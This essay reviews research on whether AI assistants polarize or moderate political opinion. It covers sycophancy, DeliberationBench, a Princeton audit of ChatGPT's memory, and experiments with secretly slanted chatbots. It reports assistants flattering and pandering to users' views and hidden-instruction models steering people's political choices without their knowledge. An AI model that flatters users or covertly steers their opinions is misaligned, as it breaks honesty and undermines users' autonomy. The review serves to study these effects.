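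OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and by February hundreds of millions of people on its free tier could see them. Brady and Finkel report that within six weeks the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. Google has told advertisers that it plans to bring ads to Gemini, and Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target ads elsewhere.

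OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger lies instead in many small design decisions that each keep people talking a little longer. The GPT-4o update shows that optimizing for short-term approval can make an assistant flatter users, but also that a company may undo the change when users complain. The update came before ChatGPT carried advertisements, and companies that sell subscriptions also want their customers to return, so advertising would strengthen an existing incentive.

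The evidence on what users want is mixed. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people chose validating chatbots over challenging ones. In work by Cheng and colleagues, people who received a chatbot's approval were 13% more willing to return for similar advice than those who received disapproval. But both comparisons were with chatbots that contradicted or disapproved of the user.

Conlon and Schwardmann instead asked whether people want more flattery than they already get, and found that they don't. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they give a company no reason to add flattery. People seem to dislike contradiction without wanting endless praise. This only partly answers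 Brady and Finkel, because someone venting about politics may want more praise than someone deciding how to invest three dollars.

Brady and Finkel also argue that the encouraging results come from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge people. That is true of the experiments on conspiracy theories, but the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had no such instructions, and other researchers report that assistants moderate opinions even when they have information about a user's politics.

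Models have not become steadily more flattering either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the share supporting the user's leaning had not risen significantly since 2024. Even if the slight upward trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the version told to build confidence, and that version did not push people's choices apart. However, the researchers ran their experiment in March 2026, only weeks after advertisements reached ChatGPT, so the trend provides almost no evidence about how advertising will affect models.

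## Ordinary assistants asked about policy

Most people who ask about a tax plan or a voting law use an assistant that hasn't been instructed to persuade them, flatter them or speak for a party. In 2026 several commentators argued that these ordinary conversations could undo some of the damage done by social media. They tend to conflate the claim that assistants moderate people's opinions with the claim that assistants make people dislike their opponents less.

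Either claim can be true without the other. Kim and colleagues' chatbots changed people's feelings but not their opinions, and the Reddit comments that Wang and colleagues studied became more one-sided but less hostile. The main tests of ordinary assistants on policy have measured opinions, or only the assistants' answers, so they provide little evidence about dislike.

### The *Financial Times* test

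John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026) started from tens of thousands of survey answers about policies and social beliefs. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans.

None of the survey's respondents talked to an assistant for the test. James Rosen-Birch, a technologist who criticized it in UnHerd (2026), describes the method. Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, which were themselves language models, and told half of them what to believe on the basis of the survey. They then discussed political subjects with the main assistants. To estimate where each user would end up, Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average:

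new opinion = 0.8 × user's starting opinion + 0.2 × assistant's answer

All the assistants pulled users away from both extremes. Grok pulled toward the centre-right, which would move most people slightly to the right but bring conservative hardliners closer to the middle. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled about equally hard toward the centre-left, which would move most people slightly to the left but bring the far left closer to the middle. The pattern held when the assistants knew a user's politics, and when Burn-Murdoch accounted for Democrats and Republicans using different assistants.

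The test therefore measured what assistants said and used the formula to calculate the effect on people. That formula almost guarantees some convergence. The table applies it to two invented users on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right).

| | Left-wing user | Right-wing user | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 5 | 95 | 90 |
| The assistant answers 45 to both | 13 | 85 | 72 |
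| The assistant answers 100 to both | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| The assistant answers 25 to one and 65 to the other | 9 | 89 | 80 |

If both users get the same answer, the distance between them shrinks by a fifth, even when the answer is extreme. Tailored answers weaken the effect, but the distance grows only if the two answers are further apart than the users were. Burn-Murdoch found that the assistants' answers lie between the extremes and vary less than the users' opinions do. That doesn't show whether a person's opinion would move, or how far.

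### Which criticisms hold

Rosen-Birch is right about the 20%. The article supports that figure by citing experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose chatbots had instructions to persuade. An assistant that explains a tax credit because someone asked isn't trying to persuade and would probably change people's views less.

Rosen-Birch's objection to simulated users is weaker because, by his own description, the calculation used only their starting opinions. He reasonably doubts that one language model's response to another can show how a person would respond, but whether the conversation changed the simulated users' opinions didn't affect the result.

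Rosen-Birch also writes that the article ignores sycophancy, but Burn-Murdoch did check for it. Other evidence suggests that the check may have been too mild. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and who expressed a political outlook without naming it. The assistants moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, and recommended different news sources to different users.

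The two results are compatible. If an assistant would normally answer 45 but tells a user at 95 that its answer is 65, it has moved toward the user and still pulls the user toward the middle. But *AI Pandering* found the strongest pandering with extreme users, the people Burn-Murdoch expects assistants to moderate.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the British blog From Arse to Elbow, raises a more basic problem about what counts as "extreme". It reports, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, that the survey data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left end of the scale was essentially Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the apparent moderation on the left is movement away from ordinary Democratic opinion.

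The political label an assistant gets also depends on the questions asked. Rosen-Birch objects to calling Grok centre-right when it once referred to itself as "MechaHitler", while The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* cites an analysis in which Grok 4 scored slightly further left than Claude. A single centre is even harder to define in a country with many parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots tend to favour certain Danish parties when people ask how to vote.

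*From Arse to Elbow* also discusses why opinions stayed in two camps if assistants really moderate them, and suggests sycophancy as a possible reason. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that if everyone moves a fifth of the way toward the same point, the two camps get closer together but remain separate.

### DeliberationBench

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to rate a set of policy proposals, talk to an AI model, and rate the proposals again. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V3.1. The models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Three quarters of participants discussed the proposals, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

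All 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, so the researchers could compare the effect of talking to an assistant with that of deliberating with other people.

About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, which did not happen among people who talked about travel. The shifts were modest compared with those in experiments where chatbots had instructions to persuade, which supports Rosen-Birch's complaint about the 20%. The six models had very similar effects. Burn-Murdoch placed Grok on the other side of the centre from GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, but that difference may have little effect on users.

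The conversations did not bring the parties' opinions closer together. Hewitt and colleagues measured the gap between the average Democrat's opinion and the average Republican's. It had fallen by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the deliberative polls, but after conversations with the models it rose by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

An assistant can shift average opinion as much as a poll does without narrowing the gap between the parties. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal at 7 and Republicans at 4, with equal numbers in each party. If a poll moves Democrats up by 0.35 and Republicans by 0.65, average opinion rises by 0.5 and the gap falls from 3 to 2.7. If an assistant moves both up by 0.5, average opinion rises by the same amount but the gap remains 3.

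The standard deviation of all participants' opinions increased by about 0.1 after the conversations, whereas it had decreased in the polls. This increase was not significantly larger than among people who talked about travel, so it is weak evidence that the assistants moved people's opinions further apart. The evidence against a large moderating effect is stronger. The published p-value implies a margin of error of between 0.1 and 0.2 points around the 0.03, so the assistants may have narrowed the distance between the parties slightly, but probably not by as much as the polls did.

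A ten-minute chat is a much smaller treatment than a deliberative poll. The choice of proposals also limits the result, since more than half concerned chatbots themselves and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. They also had not preregistered the comparison between the parties. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that chatbots without special instructions made political opinions neither more nor less extreme. Assistants did make people's choices more alike in experiments on mostly unfamiliar decisions, but people come to policy questions with opinions they have held for years.

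Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference from the polls, because an assistant tells people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent does. They did not test this. A deliberative poll also lets people hear from opponents directly, which may moderate them in ways that a summary of the same arguments cannot.

They did not ask how participants felt about the other party, so nobody knows whether the conversations with assistants reduced affective polarization. The 2019 poll that supplied some of the proposals had reduced both affective polarization and disagreement. The nearest evidence on assistants is the discouraging overall result of *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, but the AI in that experiment was told to take a side, so it was not an ordinary assistant.

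### Is it good to influence people as a deliberative poll does?

DeliberationBench is meant to judge influence as well as measure it. An assistant does well if it moves people's opinions in the same direction that deliberation did. This standard is attractive because Democrats and Republicans can accept it without agreeing on where opinion should go, as long as they accept that deliberation is a legitimate way to change one's mind.

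But an assistant could move people in the same direction by other means. Suppose a poll raised support for nuclear power because participants learned about new reactor designs. An assistant that raised support by the same amount by exaggerating the dangers of coal would get the same score. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ and advise against training models to do well on the benchmark.

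They also acknowledge that a deliberative poll isn't neutral, because somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that its ideal comes from Western liberal democracy. An assistant with newer or better information might rightly move people in the opposite direction from the poll. *AI and democratic publics* rejects deliberation as the starting point, arguing that scholars of AI and democracy pay too much attention to it and to choosing citizens by lot, and should study the lasting publics through which people act together. A party or a protest movement changes politics partly by organizing people who already agree, and a benchmark based on small discussion groups doesn't measure that.

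The benchmark seems most useful as a warning. If a model moved people sharply against the results of the polls, especially in a way that benefited its maker, somebody should find out why. A good score proves much less, since these six models moved average opinion in the approved direction without bringing the parties closer together.

### Assistants as a centralizing medium

Even if one conversation does little, assistants could change opinion by replacing the many sources people used before. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes "diverging" media, such as the printing press and social media, from "converging" media, which give everyone a similar picture of the world. The main example of the latter is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of three newscasts. The networks competed for the same broad audience and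 relied on the same official sources, so their programmes were much alike.

Matthews expects assistants to have a similar effect, because they behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context. The Argument adds that few companies can afford the computing power that leading models require, and that these companies train on overlapping text and hire from the same few thousand researchers. ChatGPT alone has roughly 900 million weekly users. When an AI summary appears above Google's search results, people are half as likely to click on a link.

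The economics blogger Noah Smith, in an essay that *Asia Times* republished, explains why this might moderate opinion. A Democrat who talks politics with friends hears mostly from other Democrats, while a model has learned from text by people in both parties, so its answers should be closer to the national average. But *The Argument* points out that newspapers and academic publishers are heavily overrepresented in that text, and that developers then train models toward mainstream expert opinion. The philosopher Dan Williams calls assistants a "technocratising" force for this reason (Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Expert opinion often differs from moderate opinion, and on some questions it is far from the midpoint between the parties.

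Assistants are also less uniform than the networks were. Smith cites a study of 1.67 million requests on X for the AI assistants Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false.

The historical comparison with network news is weaker for partisan dislike than for opinion. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, calls the assistant "something like a digital Walter Cronkite", after the most trusted news presenter of the network era, and credits that era's shared news with keeping polarization down. But the parties also had less to fight about then. From Arse to Elbow attributes the rise in polarization since the 1970s to the end of the postwar economic consensus and to the Republican Party's turn toward divisive rhetoric against the state.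 The usual thermometer series begins in 1978, so it cannot show whether network news kept animosity low in the 1960s. Network viewers also knew their neighbours had watched the same broadcast, but someone who asks an assistant in private does not learn that her opponents got the same answer.

Mihm also cites a study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in which people moderated their views after talking to chatbots. This appears to be Hruschka and Appel's study, in which the chatbots were instructed to argue against each participant, so it is poor evidence about assistants that simply answer questions.

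### Uniform opinion

If assistants pulled everyone toward the same view, that view might be wrong. Matthews recalls that in 1961 CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. The moderate position on television then was not to take their side. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams also warns that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that assistants might reduce the diversity of views in society.

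*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns of "epistemic monocultures" that stifle dissent and suppress minority perspectives. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that how often people hear about an issue affects how important they consider it, so an assistant could narrow politics just by leaving subjects out. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a loop in which models favor common ways of writing and thinking, people absorb them, and the models' influence grows.

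Some evidence suggests that assistants make what people write more uniform. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. However, a neutral essay may reflect the assistant's phrasing more than the writer's opinion. In DeliberationBench, where people reported their own opinions, the spread of those opinions did not shrink. The hope that assistants will moderate the public and the fear that they will make everyone think alike both depend on assistants drawing opinions together, which this experiment did not find.

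### Resentment of experts

Many people already distrust universities, newspapers and health agencies, and they may also resist the influence of an assistant that repeats what those institutions say. Hanania (2026), writing in UnHerd, argues that such people would trust a chatbot because it responds to every objection without condescension and because they learn to rely on it for everyday matters such as diets and car repairs. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that conversations are usually private, so users can admit a mistake without losing face.

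Hanania is encouraged by the same study of fact-checking on X, in which Republican-leaning accounts asked for more checks than Democratic ones, even though the chatbots judged Republican posts false more often. But people who ask for a check don't necessarily accept the result, and on X everyone can see who was corrected. Matthews describes how Grok, asked about an immigration agent's fatal shooting of a driver in January 2026, contradicted the claim that the driver had tried to run the agent over. Its answer displeased many conservatives.

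Accurate corrections could even increase animosity. If an assistant corrects one party's supporters more often, they may resent the experts its answers rely on, and the party they associate with those experts. Supporters of the other party may take the corrections as proof that their opponents are fools. The two sides would then agree more about the facts but dislike each other more. Both this scenario and the assumption that agreeing on facts makes people like each other are speculative.

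Those who feel insulted could switch to an assistant that shares their politics. Hanania doubts many will, because conservatives largely ignored a right-wing alternative to Amazon and most people choose products for their usefulness. If an ordinary assistant adapted its answers to each user's politics, they would have even less reason to leave, but users would no longer all get the same news.

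## Personalized answers before the 2026 US midterms

Assistants can work like network news only if Democrats and Republicans get similar answers, but ChatGPT now draws on a user's earlier conversations when it answers. A man who has often complained to it about gun laws and a neighbour who uses it to write leaflets for the Democrats might get different accounts of the same Senate race. People can also get a one-sided account by choosing an assistant that shares their politics.

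In the days before the November 2026 midterms, personalization tilted ChatGPT's answers slightly toward the user's own party. In experiments, chatbots with much stronger slants changed people's opinions and candidate preferences. It is much less clear whether slanted answers make people dislike the other party.

### Testing ChatGPT in people's own accounts

Most audits of political answers send questions directly to a model through an API, so they leave out the instructions a company adds to its product and any user history the assistant could draw on. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers that used real accounts instead. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users between October 31 and November 3 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

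Participants first reported their party, their ideology, their feelings toward each party and how they meant to vote. The researchers did not give these answers to ChatGPT, although it might have inferred some of them from earlier conversations. A browser extension then sent political questions through each participant's account and recorded the replies. The questions included where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption, how tariffs had affected the country, and whom a Texan most concerned about the cost of living should vote for.

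The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be chance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two answers with memory off typically differ in slant by 0.5 points, all of it due to chance. If an answer with memory on typically differs from one with memory off by 0.6 points, memory accounts for only the extra 0.1. Comparing the two answers with memory on shows whether memory also makes the answers vary more.

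Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers were personalized. A judge that rated every answer slightly too far left would not distort the comparison, because the error would affect answers with and without personalization equally. But a personalized answer that mentioned the user's union job, for example, could have hinted at that person's politics.

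An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. This measure counts shifts both toward and away from the user's party. On a separate measure of direction, memory moved answers 0.10 SD toward the user's own side on average. Both results are statistically significant, the first much more clearly than the second. The researchers warn that all the figures are preliminary and may change.

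If 0.12 SD is about 0.1 points, then 0.10 SD is about 0.08. Memory would therefore move the answers that a typical Democrat and a typical Republican receive apart by a little under 0.2 points, or about 3% of the length of the scale. In Burn-Murdoch's formula, a single answer of 45 for everyone brought the two invented users from 90 points apart to 72. Answers of 43.5 for one and 46.5 for the other would bring them to 72.6. The comparison is rough because an opinion scale and a slant scale measure different things, but personalization would have to be many times stronger to push the two users further apart instead.

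### Emphasis instead of endorsement

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory did not substantially change ChatGPT's sources or tone, so the researchers attribute the slant to what the answers emphasized. In a hypothetical example, two voters ask about the cost of living, and one answer opens with prescription drug prices while the other opens with gasoline prices. Both answers could be entirely true, and neither voter would have reason to suspect a slant.

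McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. The two findings may conflict less than they seem, because an assistant can favour a candidate without telling anyone how to vote. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat first and said he had the most detailed published plan. A voter in a hurry might treat that answer as a recommendation, even though a strict judge would not call it one.

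The Princeton audit may understate how much answers differ between users in ordinary life. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and some data about past use, so the comparison answers were not completely impersonal. The researchers also wrote the questions in neutral language, whereas people who write their own often reveal their politics. In *AI Pandering*, assistants moved toward a simulated user's view in most conversations once the user had expressed an outlook. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) also reports that chatbots were "sensitive to steering" during the 2024 campaign.

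The average shift also combines people who discuss politics with ChatGPT every day and people who have only asked it for recipes. Memory could have a much larger effect on the first group, but 160 participants are too few to learn much about that group. The sample also includes only people who were willing to let researchers record answers from their accounts, although they could read each answer first and hide any part of it.

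### Partisan websites that pose as local news

An assistant can also pick up a slant from the web pages it searches. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT's answers about important House races drew on such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network of sites in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

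One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, was ChatGPT's source for its answer about affordability in Michigan. Its stated focus is Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about the Democratic candidate, Sean McCann. Ten such sites each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. They belong to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified, most of which support Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them.

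Assistants probably cite such sites more often about local races than about national politics. A House race in southwest Michigan gets far less coverage than the presidency, so a site with 16 articles about one candidate may have little competition. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small analysis of why chatbots sometimes cite Kremlin-linked websites, similarly suggested that they do so when credible information is missing. It found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated the models. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined more than 366,000 citations by AI search systems, 9% of which were to news sources. The news citations leaned strongly liberal but rarely went to outlets of low credibility.

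Users may not push companies to fix the problem. In the analysis of AI search systems, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources significantly affected how satisfied people were. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes how NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, audited chatbots from ten companies. Some models confused long-established publications with Russian imitations, so a familiar name in a citation can still mislead users.

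Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that an answer about the midterms from a leading chatbot had a 90% chance of containing a material flaw. That figure includes factual errors and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets as well as clear partisan leanings, so it does not measure how often the answers were slanted.

Slanted sources probably affect polarization differently than personalization does. If everyone who asks about the Michigan race gets an answer based on the Beacon, Republicans and Democrats read the same slanted account, which could mislead both without moving their opinions apart. It could also anger Republicans who discover the source, and they might blame the Democratic Party even if it had nothing to do with the site.

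### What a strong slant can do

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a slanted chatbot can move people who do not know about the slant. The researchers randomly assigned 299 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave the liberal and conservative versions their slant. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

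In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics, chatted freely with the model, and gave their opinions again. One topic was a policy that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, and the other was one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, as they might with an ordinary assistant. The table shows how the slanted models changed participants' support compared with the neutral one.

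| Participants and topic | Model on their own side | Model on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, liberal topic | No clear effect | Less support |
| Democrats, conservative topic | Less support | More support |
| Republicans, liberal topic | Less support | No clear effect |
| Republicans, conservative topic | No clear effect | Less support |

The conservative model did not increase Republicans' support for conservative topics, probably because they already agreed with those policies and had little room to agree more. The liberal model did not increase support for liberal topics more than the neutral model did, because the neutral model had already made both parties more supportive of them. An assistant can therefore move people in one direction even without instructions to take a side.

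In the second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among public safety, education, services for veterans, and welfare. They discussed their plan with the model and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more.

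Models on the participant's own side also changed these budgets. This result bears most directly on personalization, because if Democrats talk only to a liberal assistant and Republicans only to a conservative one, their choices can move apart. In both parties, however, the largest budget changes came from talking to the model on the other side. This does not fit the statement in Fisher and colleagues' discussion that people shifted even more when the model shared their politics.

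The slanted models worked by changing the emphasis, much as personalization seems to. They used about the same persuasion techniques as the neutral model, but the conservative model's answers focused more on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's more on equity and vulnerable residents. Only 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognized its bias, and they were influenced about as much as those who did not. A warning label might therefore offer little protection, although the experiment did not test one. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects and deliberately chose topics on which few people had firm opinions.

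Presidential candidates are a harder test, because most voters have already heard a lot about them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Three to five rounds of conversation changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

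According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, factual arguments were more persuasive than discussion of the candidates' personalities. The models sometimes got facts wrong, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. The models seemed to persuade a candidate's opponents more than they strengthened supporters' views.

An ordinary assistant with no instructions to persuade would probably have smaller effects. Nature Asia (2025) also points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. If that knowledge made them wary, a hidden slant of the same strength might persuade people more.

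In both projects, the models had larger effects on people who initially opposed the side the model favoured. A personalized assistant slants its answers toward views the user already holds, so each conversation should change the user's views less than an equally strong slant in the opposite direction would. A company that made its assistant strongly favour one party for everyone could change more votes, but it might also bring the two parties' opinions closer together, because it would mostly move supporters of the other party. Personalization can separate people only by making each side more committed to its own views. Small effects of that kind could add up over years of daily use, but neither project tested repeated use.

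### Choosing an assistant by its politics

People could also separate themselves by using different assistants. Axios predicted in 2025 that AI products would become more partisan, because companies would try to satisfy customers in Republican or Democratic states. Some companies already sell to one side. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gives the examples of Gab AI and Truth Search, both made by conservative social media companies to counter what they see as liberal bias in other chatbots.

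Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, boasts that Gab's Arya is the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing part of the political compass, a questionnaire that places answers on an economic and a social axis. He makes the claim in a promotional email quoted by Blue Square Alliance, and presents this as a permanent feature of the product. Gab's website has a small and extreme audience, but Gab AI also operates on X, where people may read its answers without knowing who made it.

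Grok is a more important case because it has far more users. In July 2025, its maker, xAI, added an instruction to treat some information from the media as biased. Fortune (2025) reports that users then complained of a shift to the right. One answer described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. A company can make such a change overnight by editing a few lines of instructions, so a description of Grok's political slant may soon be out of date.

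Little is known about how far people choose assistants for political reasons. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 American adults surveyed that February, 44% had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Grok's users included 11% of men and 4% of women. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026) adds that Grok was gaining users with lower incomes and less education and losing users with higher incomes and more education. Sex, income and education are poor substitutes for asking people which party they support, although American men are somewhat more Republican than women.

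Even complete partisan sorting would leave most Republicans with assistants other than Grok. If Republicans and those who lean Republican make up about 45% of adults, and the 8% of adults who use Grok all came from that group, Grok would reach fewer than one in five of them.

The clearest partisan split in which assistants people use is among those who work in politics. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* describes a survey of campaign professionals in which Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and almost all Grok users were Republicans. But campaign staff are more partisan than ordinary voters, and they choose tools for their work.

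Among the wider public, EMI Research Solutions' *Who knows generative AI?* found that 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were familiar with ChatGPT, though not all of them necessarily used it. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least weekly in late 2025. The difference disappeared after they accounted for education, industry and occupation, so it seems to come from people's jobs and schooling more than from their politics. The same could be true of which assistant people use, since many use the one their employer provides.

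Sorting would also matter only if the assistants had different effects. In DeliberationBench, Grok moved opinions much as the other models did, but all six models had the same instructions, which may have removed some differences that users of the actual products would notice. DeliberationBench did not test Arya.

Political pressure could also change the mainstream assistants. An executive order limits federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Brookings argues that the White House is using neutrality as a pretext to push companies toward conservative beliefs. If companies responded by changing their assistants for everyone, Democrats and Republicans would still get the same answers, but Democrats would have a new reason to look for an alternative.

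### From slanted answers to dislike

The Princeton researchers asked participants how they felt about each party only before the questions went to ChatGPT, so the audit cannot show whether the answers changed those feelings. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions and budgets, but neither can substitute for a measure of hostility, because Walter's chatbot changed opinions on Ukraine but hardly changed feelings toward opponents.

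The results on candidates are more closely related to affective polarization. When people hear a party's name, they think mainly of its politicians, so a chatbot that makes someone prefer the other party's candidate might also raise that person's rating of the other party. A chatbot that argues for the user's own candidate might lower that rating, especially if it attacks the rival. But a voter can decide that a candidate has the better tax plan without thinking any worse of the other candidate's voters.

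The thermometer gap widened only slightly among people who talked to Kim and colleagues' chatbot, which played a fellow partisan who agreed with them. That chatbot's slant was far stronger than any slant ChatGPT's memory added before the midterms. A shift of 0.1 points in emphasis would be unlikely to make people noticeably more hostile.

A product built for one side could do more harm, because its maker has no reason to be fair to the other side's voters. A conservative who asks Arya about a housing bill may learn only the arguments against it. If he asks why anyone would vote for the bill's supporters, the answer could give him a reason to despise those voters.

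## From one conversation to a whole population

An assistant can change a country's average feelings only if many people use it and its effect outlasts the conversation. Researchers have measured enough about outgroup chatbots for a rough estimate. On the simplest assumptions, if a tenth of American adults talked to one every week, the lasting change would probably offset less than a year of the long-run rise in affective polarization. No such estimate is possible yet for assistants that make people more hostile.

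### From participants to the public

To turn an experiment's result into an effect on a whole country, we need to know five things:

- what share of adults have such conversations
- how often they have them
- how much each conversation changes their feelings
- how much of that change survives until the next one
- who chooses to take part

An experiment can overstate a chatbot's effect if its participants differ from the people who choose to use the chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation warms strong partisans toward the other party by 10 degrees and weak partisans by 2. An experiment that recruits equal numbers of each would find an average effect of 6 degrees. If only weak partisans use the chatbot at home, the effect among real users is 2 degrees, a third of the published figure.

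In their one-week follow-up, Lira Luttges and colleagues screened out Democrats who scored below 30 on a 100-point scale of political extremity, so their results describe fairly committed partisans, who are also the people most likely to avoid the other side. Voelkel and colleagues add that people may be less attentive to a treatment when they aren't being paid to complete a survey, and that in ordinary life they also hear things that contradict it.

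### How many people ask assistants about politics?

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Most live outside the United States. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Roughly a quarter used them daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information.

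Far fewer people ask about politics, and survey estimates of how many vary. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information, ranging from 8% (Pew) to 40% (the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center). It attributes the spread to differences in the survey questions. A question about chatbots, for instance, may miss people who read the AI summaries above their search results, which 65% of Americans come across at least sometimes. A broad question about AI and elections could count someone who once looked up a polling place.

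*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. Everyone answered online, so the poll may overstate use among voters as a whole. According to ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots.

None of these surveys measures how often people have political conversations with an assistant, but company data suggest that such conversations are rare. Anthropic reported that elections accounted for about 1% of conversations with Claude shortly before the 2024 presidential election, and for less earlier in the year. At that rate, someone who starts 20 conversations a week would bring up an election about once every five weeks. The 1% figure leaves out other political topics, but a small group of enthusiasts probably accounts for much of the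 political conversation. Few people seem likely to discuss the other party with an assistant every week unless a product encourages it.

### How long do the effects last?

The widest comparison of treatments is the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, who chose 25 treatments from 252 proposals and tested them all with the same questions. On average, the treatments reduced partisan animosity by 5.0 points out of 100. They also affected behavior in a dictator game, where the control group gave a supporter of the other party 17.6 of their 50 cents and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents.

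The strongest treatment was a video of British people who bonded despite their political disagreements, which reduced animosity by 10.5 points. One of the 25 treatments was a chatbot that asked people to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the parties really were. It reduced animosity by 3.3 points, less than the average treatment. The outgroup chatbot's immediate effect in the one-week follow-up study would have ranked among the strongest treatments, although the two projects used different control groups.

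About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed people who had received one of ten treatments, including the seven strongest, along with people from the control groups. Six of the ten still had a significant effect on animosity, and on average about a third of the original effect remained.

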